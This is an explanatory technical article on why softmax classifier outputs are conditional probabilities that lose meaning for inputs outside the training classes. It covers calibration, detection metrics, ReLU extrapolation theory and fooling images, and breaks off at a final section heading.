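# Why softmax outputs lose meaning for inputs outside the training classes

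## What does softmax compute, and when can its outputs be read as probabilities?

Softmax turns a list of real numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. Most neural networks that sort inputs into categories apply it as their last step, and people commonly read the results as probabilities, taking an output of 0.9 for "dog" to mean a 90% chance that a picture shows a dog. This reading has a mathematical justification for the kinds of input the network learned from, but not for an input that belongs to none of its categories, even though softmax still returns numbers that add up to one. Researchers call the problem of recognising such inputs out-of-distribution detection or open-set recognition.

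### From logits to outputs

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of K classes fixed in advance. A neural-network classifier first computes one real number for each class. This number is the logit, written a_k(x) for class k. Logits may be negative or positive and have no natural scale. Softmax exponentiates them, which makes them all positive, and divides each by the total:

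y_k(x) = exp(a_k(x)) / [exp(a_1(x)) + … + exp(a_K(x))]

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a certain photograph produces the logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Softmax output | Loss if this is the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| Horse | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.000 | |

The class with the largest logit always gets the largest output. The outputs depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three outputs. Every exponential would grow by the same factor, which would cancel in the division.

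Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labelled examples. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the output for the correct class. The last column of the table shows this loss. If the photograph is labelled "cat", the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. If it is labelled "horse", the loss is 2.41. The loss approaches zero as the output for the correct class approaches one, and it grows without limit as that output approaches zero.

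The pairing of softmax with this loss goes back to Bridle's *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990). Networks at the time commonly passed each output through a separate logistic function, which keeps it between zero and one, and minimised the squared differences from the targets. Such outputs need not add up to one, so they suit separate yes-or-no questions better than a choice of one class out of many. Bridle wanted a classifier to output the probability of each class given the input, and proposed the normalised exponential because it meets the constraints on such probabilities. The function is called softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the maximum.

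Bridle also interpreted the cross-entropy loss in terms of random labelling. If we label each training example by drawing a class at random, using the network's outputs as probabilities, the chance of getting every label right is the product of the outputs for the correct classes. Minimising the total cross-entropy maximises that product.

### Why the best outputs are the class frequencies

Softmax turns any list of numbers, however arbitrary, into positive numbers that add up to one, so this form alone does not make its outputs probabilities of anything. The loss used in training connects the outputs to real outcomes.

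Consider an input x that occurs many times in the training distribution and does not always carry the same label. It might be a tiny, blurred thumbnail that turns out to be a cat in 70% of cases, a dog in 20% and a horse in 10%. Write q_k for these true frequencies. The average loss at x is then

L(y) = −(q_1 log y_1 + … + q_K log y_K)

Outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an average loss of 0.97, because the loss is low on the cats but high on the dogs and horses. Equal outputs of one third give 1.10. Outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the frequencies, give 0.80, and all other outputs give a higher loss.

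The proof is short. The extra loss from using outputs y in place of q is the sum of q_k log(q_k / y_k) over the classes, a quantity called relative entropy. Since log t is never greater than t − 1, the negative of this sum is at most the sum of q_k(y_k / q_k − 1), which is the sum of the y_k minus the sum of the q_k. Both sums are one, so the bound is zero and the extra loss cannot be negative. It vanishes only when every y_k equals q_k. (If some class never occurs at x, its term drops out and the same argument goes through.)

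The derivative of the loss shows the same result. Bridle showed that the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the logit of class k is y_k − 1 if k is the correct class and y_k if it is not. Averaged over the labels that occur at x, the derivative is y_k − q_k. Training therefore raises the logit when the output y_k is below the true frequency q_k, lowers it when y_k is above q_k, and leaves it unchanged when the two are equal.

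Statisticians call the frequency q_k the posterior probability of class k given x. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites as a standard result that only the true conditional distribution minimises the expected cross-entropy. Softmax is not essential to this. *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) proved the corresponding result for squared error and for a form of cross-entropy that treats each output separately. In its simulations, the outputs of an ordinary network came close to summing to one without being constrained to.

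The argument depends on x occurring in the training distribution. Training minimises the average loss over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, so an input that never occurs has no weight.

### What has to go right in practice

The derivation identifies the best possible outputs, but a real network may not get near them. Richard and Lippmann tested this on artificial problems with a single numerical input, where they knew the true class probabilities. A network with 24 hidden units, trained with squared error on 4,000 samples per class, followed the true curves well wherever at least one class was likely to produce the input, and did worst where no class was. Accuracy fell when they reduced the training data to 1,000 samples per class or shrank the network to 4 hidden units. It was also fairly sensitive to the step size of the training algorithm. Reading the outputs as probabilities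 therefore requires enough data, a model flexible enough to represent the class frequencies, and optimisation that finds good parameters.

Reading softmax outputs as probabilities also requires the inputs met in use to come from the same distribution as the training data. Some differences are easy to correct, such as a change in how common each class is. Suppose a network learned to tell sick patients from healthy ones on equal numbers of each, and its output for a new patient is 0.6 for "sick". In a clinic where only one patient in ten is sick, that figure is too high. Richard and Lippmann correct it by dividing each output by the class's share of the training data and multiplying by its share in the clinic. That gives 0.6 / 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.12 for "sick" and 0.4 / 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.72 for "healthy". Rescaled to add up to one, the probability of sickness is 0.14. The correction works if sick patients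 look the same in the clinic as in the training data, healthy patients do too, and every patient belongs to one of these two classes.

### Miscalibration and inputs with no right answer

The most familiar complaint about softmax outputs is that networks are overconfident. This is a complaint about calibration, the match between confidence (the largest softmax output) and accuracy on inputs that belong to one of the training classes. Guo and colleagues explain that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

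Guo and colleagues found large gaps between confidence and accuracy in the deep networks of their day. They suggested that these gaps arise because training can keep lowering the loss after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, by pushing the correct outputs closer to one. In one of their runs, on a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the cross-entropy, so its classifications improved even as its probability estimates got worse.

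Overconfidence used to be the rule, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image networks tend to be underconfident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy on the thousand-class ImageNet benchmark with a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the Vision Transformer, an older and less accurate network.

Temperature scaling often corrects errors of either kind. It divides all the logits by one positive number fitted on fresh labelled examples. With a temperature of 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the output for "cat" drops from 0.665 to 0.506, though cat still ranks first. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. It usually minimises the same cross-entropy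 as the original training, but they argue that it helps partly because a single number fitted to new data can hardly overfit. They caution that the causes of overconfidence in very large networks are more complicated. Hekler and colleagues report that temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016.

None of this helps when the input belongs to none of the classes. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus and returns 0.15 and 0.85. The correct probability is zero for both classes, but softmax outputs must add up to one, which is appropriate only if the input is a cat or a dog. Testing the classifier's calibration on cats and dogs would not reveal the problem, because a classifier could be perfectly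 calibrated on them and still return any pair of softmax outputs for the cactus. Fakour and colleagues contrast this case with a picture containing both a cat and a dog, for which the outputs might be 0.5 and 0.5. That picture is awkward for a classifier that must name one animal, but both classes do appear in it.

An outside input belongs to none of the classes on the classifier's list (its seen classes). Any other input is valid, even if the image quality is poor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of detection benchmarks, that a blurry photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. For a classifier whose ten classes run from airplane to truck, their examples of outside inputs are an apple and a mountain. Some authors write "unknown", "unseen" or "foreign" instead of "outside". Another term, "out-of-distribution", can cover more than new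 classes. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* that some studies count an example of a known class from a new source as out-of-distribution, while others treat it as acceptable.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

One way to detect inputs outside the training classes is to use a post-hoc score, a number S(x) computed from a trained classifier without retraining it. The user picks a threshold, accepts x if S(x) reaches it, and rejects x otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest softmax output as their score, now known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For the photograph in the table, the MSP is 0.665.

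Richard and Lippmann had earlier recommended a similar rule, rejecting an input when all its outputs fall below a threshold, so that a person could read a doubtful digit on a cheque. A doubtful digit still belongs to one of the training classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP separately as a detector of wrong answers and as a detector of inputs from a different distribution.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector. If one input in a hundred is an outside input, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report AUROC and FPR95 instead. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid input scores higher than a randomly chosen outside input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of outside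 inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of valid ones, so lower is better.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept most outside inputs, because a couple of low-scoring valid inputs can force a low threshold. In an invented example, one of 20 valid inputs scores 0.40, one scores 0.55 and the other 18 score above 0.90. Five outside inputs score 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85. There are 20 × 5 = 100 ways to pair a valid input with an outside one. The valid input has the higher score in all 90 pairs involving the 18 high scorers, in two pairs involving the input at 0.55 and in one involving the input at 0.40, so the AUROC is 0.93. The highest threshold that accepts 95% of the valid inputs, or 19 out of 20, is 0.55. Three of the five outside inputs score above it, so the FPR95 is 60%.

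FPR95 also depends on which inputs count as "positive". The definition above, set out formally in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), treats valid inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues treat outside inputs as positive. Read literally, their convention makes FPR95 the share of valid inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outside ones. In the example, the detector must catch all five outside inputs to reach 95%, and it then rejects two of the 20 valid ones, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 10% instead of 60%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also treats outside inputs as positive but sets the threshold using the valid ones. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided that the sign of the score changes along with the labels.

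## What are softmax probabilities conditional on?

Every example in a classifier's training set is labelled with one of the classifier's classes. Training therefore pushes the softmax outputs towards the class frequencies among inputs that belong to one of those classes. This makes the outputs probabilities conditional on the input belonging to one of the classes, and they don't measure how likely that is.

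### The closed-world assumption

The usual name for this condition, the closed-world assumption, comes from database theory. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter asked how a program should answer a question when its database has no relevant entry. Suppose an airline's database lists its flights and the cities they connect, and no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse. Most people would conclude that it doesn't, but the missing entry doesn't logically prove this. Under what Reiter called the open-world assumption, the answer is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats any such fact as false if it cannot prove it true.

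The assumption saves space because the database can leave out the flights that do not connect two given cities, which far outnumber those that do. But it works only if the database is complete. Reiter stressed that it presumes total knowledge of the domain, and thought most applications of the time met this requirement.

*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) gives the version of the assumption that applies to classifiers: the classes are fixed in advance, and every sample, in training and in testing, belongs to one of them. This is closer to domain closure than to the database assumption about missing facts. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, used "domain closure" for the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. A softmax classifier applies the same assumption to classes, so if the classes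 are cat, dog and horse, evidence against cat and dog counts as evidence for horse.

Zhang, Liu and Suen list the closed-world assumption separately from the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. The same-distribution assumption implies the closed-world assumption, because all the training data belong to seen classes. But the closed-world assumption can hold when the distribution changes. In the clinic example, the class shares changed, but every patient was still either sick or healthy, so reweighting could correct the outputs. Reweighting can't assign any probability to an outside class, because the rescaled outputs for the seen classes still add up to one.

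### Splitting a class probability into two factors

Let y be the class of input x, and let s be the event that x belongs to some seen class. If x belongs to the seen class k, then s is true as well. So "y = k" and "y = k and s" are the same event, and the product rule of probability gives

p(y=k|x) = p(y=k, s|x) = p(s|x) × p(y=k|x, s)

The left-hand side is the overall probability of class k, which takes outside classes into account. The factor p(s|x) is the validity of x, and the last factor is the conditional probability of class k given that x is valid. The conditional probabilities of the seen classes add up to one, so their overall probabilities add up to the validity. The remainder, 1 − p(s|x), is the probability that x is an outside input.

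Softmax outputs estimate only the probability of a class given that the input is valid, because the training distribution contains only valid inputs. The loss does not depend on p(s|x), the probability that the input is valid. Some papers write the condition into their notation. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) defines the softmax output as the probability of a class given that x belongs to the known classes. *SmoothOperator* (2026) does the same, and uses a separate score to indicate whether x belongs to any of them. *Radial Prediction Layers* (Herta and Voigt, 2019) keeps the shorter notation p(y=k|x) for softmax but points out that it relies on the closed-world assumption. It proposes replacing softmax with an output layer whose class probabilities can add up to less than one.

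Since validity cannot exceed one, the conditional probability of a class is never lower than its overall probability, and it can be much higher. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an outside input whose validity is 0.1 and whose likeliest seen class has an overall probability of 0.09, so the conditional probability of that class is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. A network that outputs 0.9 here has estimated the conditional probability correctly, but anyone who reads the output as an overall probability will overestimate it by a factor of ten. Hsu and colleagues offer this as one explanation of overconfidence. Their condition is that x comes from the training distribution, which differs slightly from s. For a network trained on photographs, a sketch of a dog would fail their condition even though it belongs to a seen class.

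The softmax outputs and the overall probabilities give the seen classes the same relative odds, because the validity cancels when one class's overall probability is divided by another's. If the outputs make cat three times as likely as dog, cat is also three times as likely overall. An ideal softmax classifier therefore ranks the seen classes correctly even when x is almost certainly an outside input.

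The MSP also cannot be smaller than 1/K, because the K outputs add up to one and therefore average 1/K. With two classes, it is at least 0.5, and with three it is at least 0.33. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes the problem as the lack of a "none of the above" option. Equal outputs of 1/K cannot serve as that option, because they are also the correct outputs for a valid input that is equally likely to belong to each class.

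If x has no chance of belonging to a seen class, the conditional probabilities are undefined. Both p(s|x) and the overall probability of each seen class are zero, so each conditional probability would be zero divided by zero. This is true of the cactus given to a cat-and-dog classifier, so the classifier's outputs for it can't be estimates of conditional probabilities.

### A worked example with overlapping classes

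When classes overlap, we can calculate all these quantities. *Latent Cognizance* (Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul, 2021) includes a simulation with four classes, where each input is a point in the plane. The points of each class follow a normal distribution with covariance 9I, so they form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction. The seen classes A, B and C are centred at (0, 0), (9, 6) and (0, 12), and each has a prior probability of 10%, meaning that it accounts for 10% of all inputs. The outside class D is centred at (4.5, 6), in the middle of the other three, and has a prior probability of 70%.

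The input x = (4.5, 6) lies at the centre of D. The density of a class at distance d from its centre is proportional to exp(−d²/18), with the same constant for every class. Each class's weight at x is this exponential multiplied by the class's prior. Dividing the weights by their total over all four classes gives the overall probabilities. Dividing the weights of A, B and C by the total for those three gives the probabilities conditional on the class being A, B or C.

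| Class | Prior | Squared distance from x | exp(−d²/18) | Weight | Overall probability | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 56.25 | 0.044 | 0.0044 | 0.006 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.1 | 20.25 | 0.325 | 0.0325 | 0.044 | 0.787 |
| C | 0.1 | 56.25 | 0.044 | 0.0044 | 0.006 | 0.107 |
| D (outside) | 0.7 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.7000 | 0.944 | none |

The validity of x is the sum of the overall probabilities of A, B and C, or 0.056. An ideal softmax classifier with three outputs gives B a probability of 0.79 here, although only 4% of the inputs at this point belong to B and 94% belong to D. The factorisation accounts for the gap, since 0.056 × 0.787 = 0.044. (Nakjai and colleagues rounded their points down to whole numbers, so their own probabilities differ slightly.)

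A small move to (2.5, 6) lowers the ideal MSP from 0.79 to its minimum of 0.33, because this point is equally far from the centres of A, B and C and each has a conditional probability of one third. The validity barely changes, at 0.049. At the centre of A, the conditional probability of A is 0.998, but its overall probability is only 0.76, because D is so common that nearly a quarter of the inputs even there come from D.

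### Does a trained network learn the conditional probabilities?

These figures describe an ideal classifier. Nakjai and colleagues tested which of the two probabilities a real network's outputs would match. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 16 units and three softmax outputs, on about 1,500 points from A, B and C, leaving out D. They compared its outputs on about 500 new points with the exact overall and conditional probabilities, which they could calculate because they had generated the data. They repeated the experiment with five different priors for D, splitting the remaining probability equally among A, B and C. The networks classified between 92.8% and 94.6% of the test points correctly.

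The two middle columns below show the results of the previous table's calculation for the point (4.5, 6). The last two columns show the mean squared errors that Nakjai and colleagues report, averaged over the three classes.

| Prior of D | Validity at (4.5, 6) | Overall probability of B at (4.5, 6) | Error against overall probabilities | Error against conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
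| 0.10 | 0.553 | 0.435 | 0.0044 | 0.0017 |
| 0.40 | 0.171 | 0.135 | 0.0299 | 0.0009 |
| 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.0748 | 0.0017 |
| 0.91 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.1424 | 0.0010 |
| 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.1876 | 0.0008 |

The outputs were closer to the conditional probabilities in all five cases. When D made up 94% of inputs, the error against the overall probabilities was more than 200 times the error against the conditional ones. On the scale of the outputs (after taking square roots), the typical error was about 0.43 against the overall probabilities and 0.03 against the conditional ones. The error was largest for class B, whose centre is nearest to that of D. When D made up 10% of inputs, the two readings were hard to tell apart, and for class A the overall probabilities fitted slightly better (0.0011 against 0.0024). The factorisation implies this, because the two probabilities are nearly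 equal wherever validity is close to one.

The design of the experiment explains much of the pattern. A, B and C had equal priors in every case, and Nakjai and colleagues left D out of training, so all five networks learned from samples of the same distribution. The conditional probability of B at (4.5, 6) is 0.787 in every row of the table. As D became more common, the correct overall probabilities moved away from the outputs, but there was no reason for the outputs to change. Theory implies this for an ideal classifier, and the simulation shows that a small network trained on 1,500 points came close to the ideal.

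But it did so only on test points from the seen classes, which fall mostly where training points are plentiful. Even the centre of D has training points nearby, because the clouds of A, B and C overlap there. A training set of 1,500 points would have three or four in each unit square around it, compared with about nine at the centre of a seen class. The result is therefore weak evidence about regions without training data. At (−40, 6), for example, the correct conditional probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. But no training point would fall near that point, so a network could output something quite different without increasing its training loss.

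Nakjai and colleagues also use their result to explain why MSP has had limited success at detecting outside inputs. Softmax outputs are conditional probabilities, so they cannot all be low anywhere. Overall probabilities would all be low around the centre of D, and a threshold on the largest would reject inputs there. Nakjai and colleagues take this as support for estimating validity from the logits instead.

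### Why examples of the seen classes do not determine validity

Validity depends on how common outside inputs are and on what they look like. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make this explicit with Bayes' theorem. Writing o for the event that x is an outside input,

p(s|x) = p(x|s) p(s) / [p(x|s) p(s) + p(x|o) p(o)]

Examples of the seen classes provide information about p(x|s), the density of valid inputs, but not about p(x|o), the density of outside inputs, or p(s), the fraction of inputs in use that are valid.

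Suppose instead that the outside inputs, still 70% of all inputs, are spread evenly over a square with sides of 200 centred on (0, 0). A, B and C stay the same, each with a prior of 0.1. The table compares the validity of two points under this even spread and under the cloud D.

| Point | Outside inputs clustered around (4.5, 6) | Outside inputs spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 6) | 0.06 | 0.98 |
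| (40, 6) | above 0.999999 | practically zero |

The answers are reversed at the point (40, 6). It lies more than ten standard deviations from the centre of B, so a valid input would almost never appear there. If all outside inputs belong to D, B is still by far the likelier source, because D's centre is even further away. But if outside inputs can appear anywhere in the square, the point is almost certainly an outside input. The training data for A, B and C would be the same in both cases, and so would the ideal softmax outputs.

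Another approach is to estimate the density p(x|s) and reject inputs where it is low. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this density ranks inputs exactly as validity would if the outside inputs were uniform noise, as in the right-hand column. They argue that this is a poor assumption for images. Being able to tell photographs of certain objects from random pixels is little help in telling them from photographs of other objects.

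Examples of outside inputs would supply some of the missing information. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider a classifier trained with such examples as an extra class, K + 1. Its best possible outputs are the overall probabilities for the original K classes and one minus the validity for the extra class. These outputs are correct for the outside inputs used in training, in the proportion used, but other outside inputs may look quite different. Hsu and colleagues see no principled way to learn validity without outside examples, and conclude that a method that lacks them must bring in assumptions or prior knowledge.

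Even a large collection of unlabelled inputs from actual use may not be enough. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) considers a collection that mixes known classes with a new one. The labelled data show what each known class looks like, but the new class's share and distribution remain undetermined, because unlabelled inputs that resemble class A may belong to A or to a new class that partly resembles it. One remedy is to assume that the shares of all the classes are known. Another is to assume that the new class is separable from the known ones, which is difficult to ensure in practice.

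### Inputs that belong to more than one class

The closed-world assumption is that the list of classes is complete, so every input belongs to at least one of them. Softmax also requires the classes to be exclusive, so no input belongs to more than one. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

The picture with both a cat and a dog has a validity of one, but it violates exclusivity. Fakour and colleagues point out that a network might give each animal a probability of 0.9 if softmax allowed it. A reader could therefore easily mistake outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 for indecision between the two.

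If a picture contains both a cat and a dog, and labellers who must choose one animal choose the cat half the time, then 0.5 is the correct probability that the label is "cat", but the probability that the picture contains a cat is one. Softmax outputs therefore tend to understate the probability that a class is present when classes occur together, whereas they overstate it for an input outside the training classes. The sum of the class probabilities also no longer measures validity, because it can exceed one. If a cat and a dog are each present with probability 0.9, the sum is 1.8.

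Both conditions fail in the ImageNet benchmark. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled its 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that 33.3% had more than one valid label. One image originally labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. Sometimes a single object fits two classes, as a wool cardigan fits both "cardigan" and "wool". The original label often depended on the search query that retrieved the image, even if another object was more prominent.

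The 33.3% figure depends on how hard the annotators looked. Earlier relabelling projects found that between 11.0% and 21.6% of images had several labels. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original instructions, which asked annotators to find every object. They later limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because tiny objects recognisable only from their surroundings had made the labels depend too much on each annotator's effort.

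A further 3.8% of the images, or nearly 1,900, contained no object from any of the thousand classes. These are outside inputs by the definition used here, yet the benchmark labels each one with a seen class. Volkov and colleagues exclude them when measuring accuracy because no answer could be right. They did not check the training images. If those include similar cases, a network trained on them is directly trained to assign seen classes to outside inputs.

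## What do trained networks output for inputs that belong to no class?

An ideal softmax classifier outputs conditional probabilities, but a real network may not do even that for an input outside the training classes. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs, so its outputs for any other input are extrapolations.

### Extrapolation depends on the network's design

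In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) fitted small networks to points on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, and plotted the predictions beyond the range of the training data. An ordinary network's predictions continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. When they added a single layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size, the predictions soon levelled off. The training data and the loss were the same, so the difference came from the network's design. These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but a classifier's logits are also unrestricted numbers.

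Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *GIM*, trained a network on three clouds of points in the plane and coloured the whole plane by the network's largest output. The output was high across large areas without training points. A fourth cloud, left out of training, fell in one of these areas, and the network assigned it to the third class with a high output.

### Why the largest output tends to one in ReLU networks

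Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the largest softmax output tends to one as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. Their theorem covers networks whose hidden units use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers may be fully connected, convolutional or residual.

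The proof uses the fact that each hidden unit is either on, passing its number along, or off, passing zero. While no unit switches, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, so every logit is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant). Each pattern of on and off units applies in one flat-sided region of the input space. There are finitely many such regions, and each is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

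The points tx, for growing t, trace a ray from the origin through an input x. Each region is convex, so it contains the segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it cannot return. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + c_k, where v_k and c_k are the weights and the constant for class k in that region. The class with the largest slope v_k · x eventually has the largest logit, and the gap between it and every other logit grows linearly with t. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the output for that class tends to one.

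Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier takes two numbers as input, and one region covers all points where neither number is negative. In this region, the logit for cat is 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 1 and the logit for dog is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 2. Along the ray through (1, 1), where both inputs equal t, the logits are 0.3t + 1 for cat and 0.2t + 2 for dog.

| t | Logit for cat | Logit for dog | Output for cat | Output for cat at temperature 10 |
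|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.269 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 16 | 12 | 0.982 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 31 | 22 | 0.9999 | 0.711 |
| 1,000 | 301 | 202 | practically 1 | 0.99995 |

The last column shows why temperature scaling doesn't help. Dividing the logits by 10 makes the lead grow ten times more slowly, but it still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option would not catch these inputs either, because they get the highest outputs.

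The theorem holds for "almost any" direction because two classes can tie for the largest slope. Along the vertical ray, where x₁ stays at zero, both logits in the example grow by 0.1 per step, so the output for dog stays at 0.731 along the whole ray. Tilting the ray slightly would break the tie. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. This condition would fail, for instance, in a region where every hidden unit is off, because all the logits are constant there. Hein and colleagues consider it very weak for a normally trained network.

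An output near one can be the correct conditional probability. For the round clouds A, B and C in the earlier simulation, the ideal logits are affine functions of the input, so the largest ideal output also tends to one along almost every ray. The ideal outputs for A and C are equal at (−40, 6), but at (−80, 12), twice as far along the same ray, the ideal output for C is 0.9997. If the clouds had heavier tails, such as those of a Student's t distribution, the ideal outputs would tend to one third each. A training set has few or no points far out in the tails, so it provides little evidence about which case applies. A ReLU network's largest output tends to one in both cases, and not necessarily for the right class.

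Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied what happens when a single feature grows, rather than every coordinate at once. This is a realistic concern for tables of medical measurements, which have no fixed maximum. They proved that, under similar conditions, the outputs of a ReLU classifier approach fixed values, so moving further from the data eventually stops raising the measured uncertainty. They extended the result to other uncertainty measures, including the entropy of the outputs (how evenly they are spread), and to averages over several networks.

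### Networks whose outputs level off

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute each logit from the distances between the input and the training points:

a_k(x) = c_k1 exp(−γd_1²) + … + c_kN exp(−γd_N²)

Here d_i is the distance from x to training point i, the c's are learned weights, and the positive number γ controls how quickly a training point's influence fades. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each softmax output is close to 1/K.

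They also calculate how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. Two logits can then differ by at most C exp(−γr²), where C is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. It follows that every output is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log[C / log(1 + Kε)]

With three classes, γ = 1 and C = 10, all outputs are within 0.01 of one third when the input is at least 2.42 from every training point.

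A low maximum output helps a detector flag inputs that belong to no class, but it is no more justified as a class probability than a high one. At the point (40, 6) in the simulation, the ideal output for B is almost exactly 1, but a radial basis function network with a small enough radius of influence would output about one third.

The ReLU theorem also may not apply to networks that use layer normalisation. Multiplying the input by ten may make a hidden layer's numbers about ten times larger, but normalisation cancels the increase. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* shows that a transformer's predictions have a fixed bound if it normalises its final representation before computing them. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) derives a similar bound from the fact that a normalised vector of d numbers has a Euclidean length of at most √d before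 any learned rescaling.

Such a bound prevents the logits from growing without limit, but the softmax outputs can still be extreme. If ten logits must all lie between −10 and 10, the largest softmax output can exceed 0.9999999. Ziomek and colleagues prove their guarantee for infinitely wide networks that have a normalisation anywhere inside and are trained by gradient descent on a regression loss. They also show that some networks with layer normalisation minimise the training loss but have unbounded outputs.

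### High outputs for images with ordinary pixel values

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, typically from 0 to 1. To test how much scaling is needed in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the largest output reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and 28.1 for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

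Most of these magnified images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so they were no longer valid images. When Hein and colleagues moved those values back into the range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a largest output above 95%. Many of the corrected images would have been mostly white, because at a factor of 8.1 about 88% of uniformly random pixel values exceed the maximum and are reduced to it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee high outputs for valid images, but its construction still leads to valid images with high outputs.

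In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that belong to no class but get a high output for one. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a change if it raises the output for some class. With a digit classifier, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images with outputs of at least 99.99% for each digit. High outputs were harder to reach with noise-like images on AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median of the best outputs across the thousand classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had images above 99%. Images built from regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

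Many of the patterned images contained a feature of the target class. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier only needs features that distinguish one class from the others, so the region of input space it assigns to a class may be much larger than the region that class's training examples occupy.

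Nguyen and colleagues also added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. For the digit classifier, the algorithm still found new images with outputs of 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, one round cut the median output for newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that the patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. Both sets of images came from a deliberate search for high outputs, so they show that such inputs exist but give little indication of how often a classifier will receive one by chance.

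### Why the largest output can still be a useful signal

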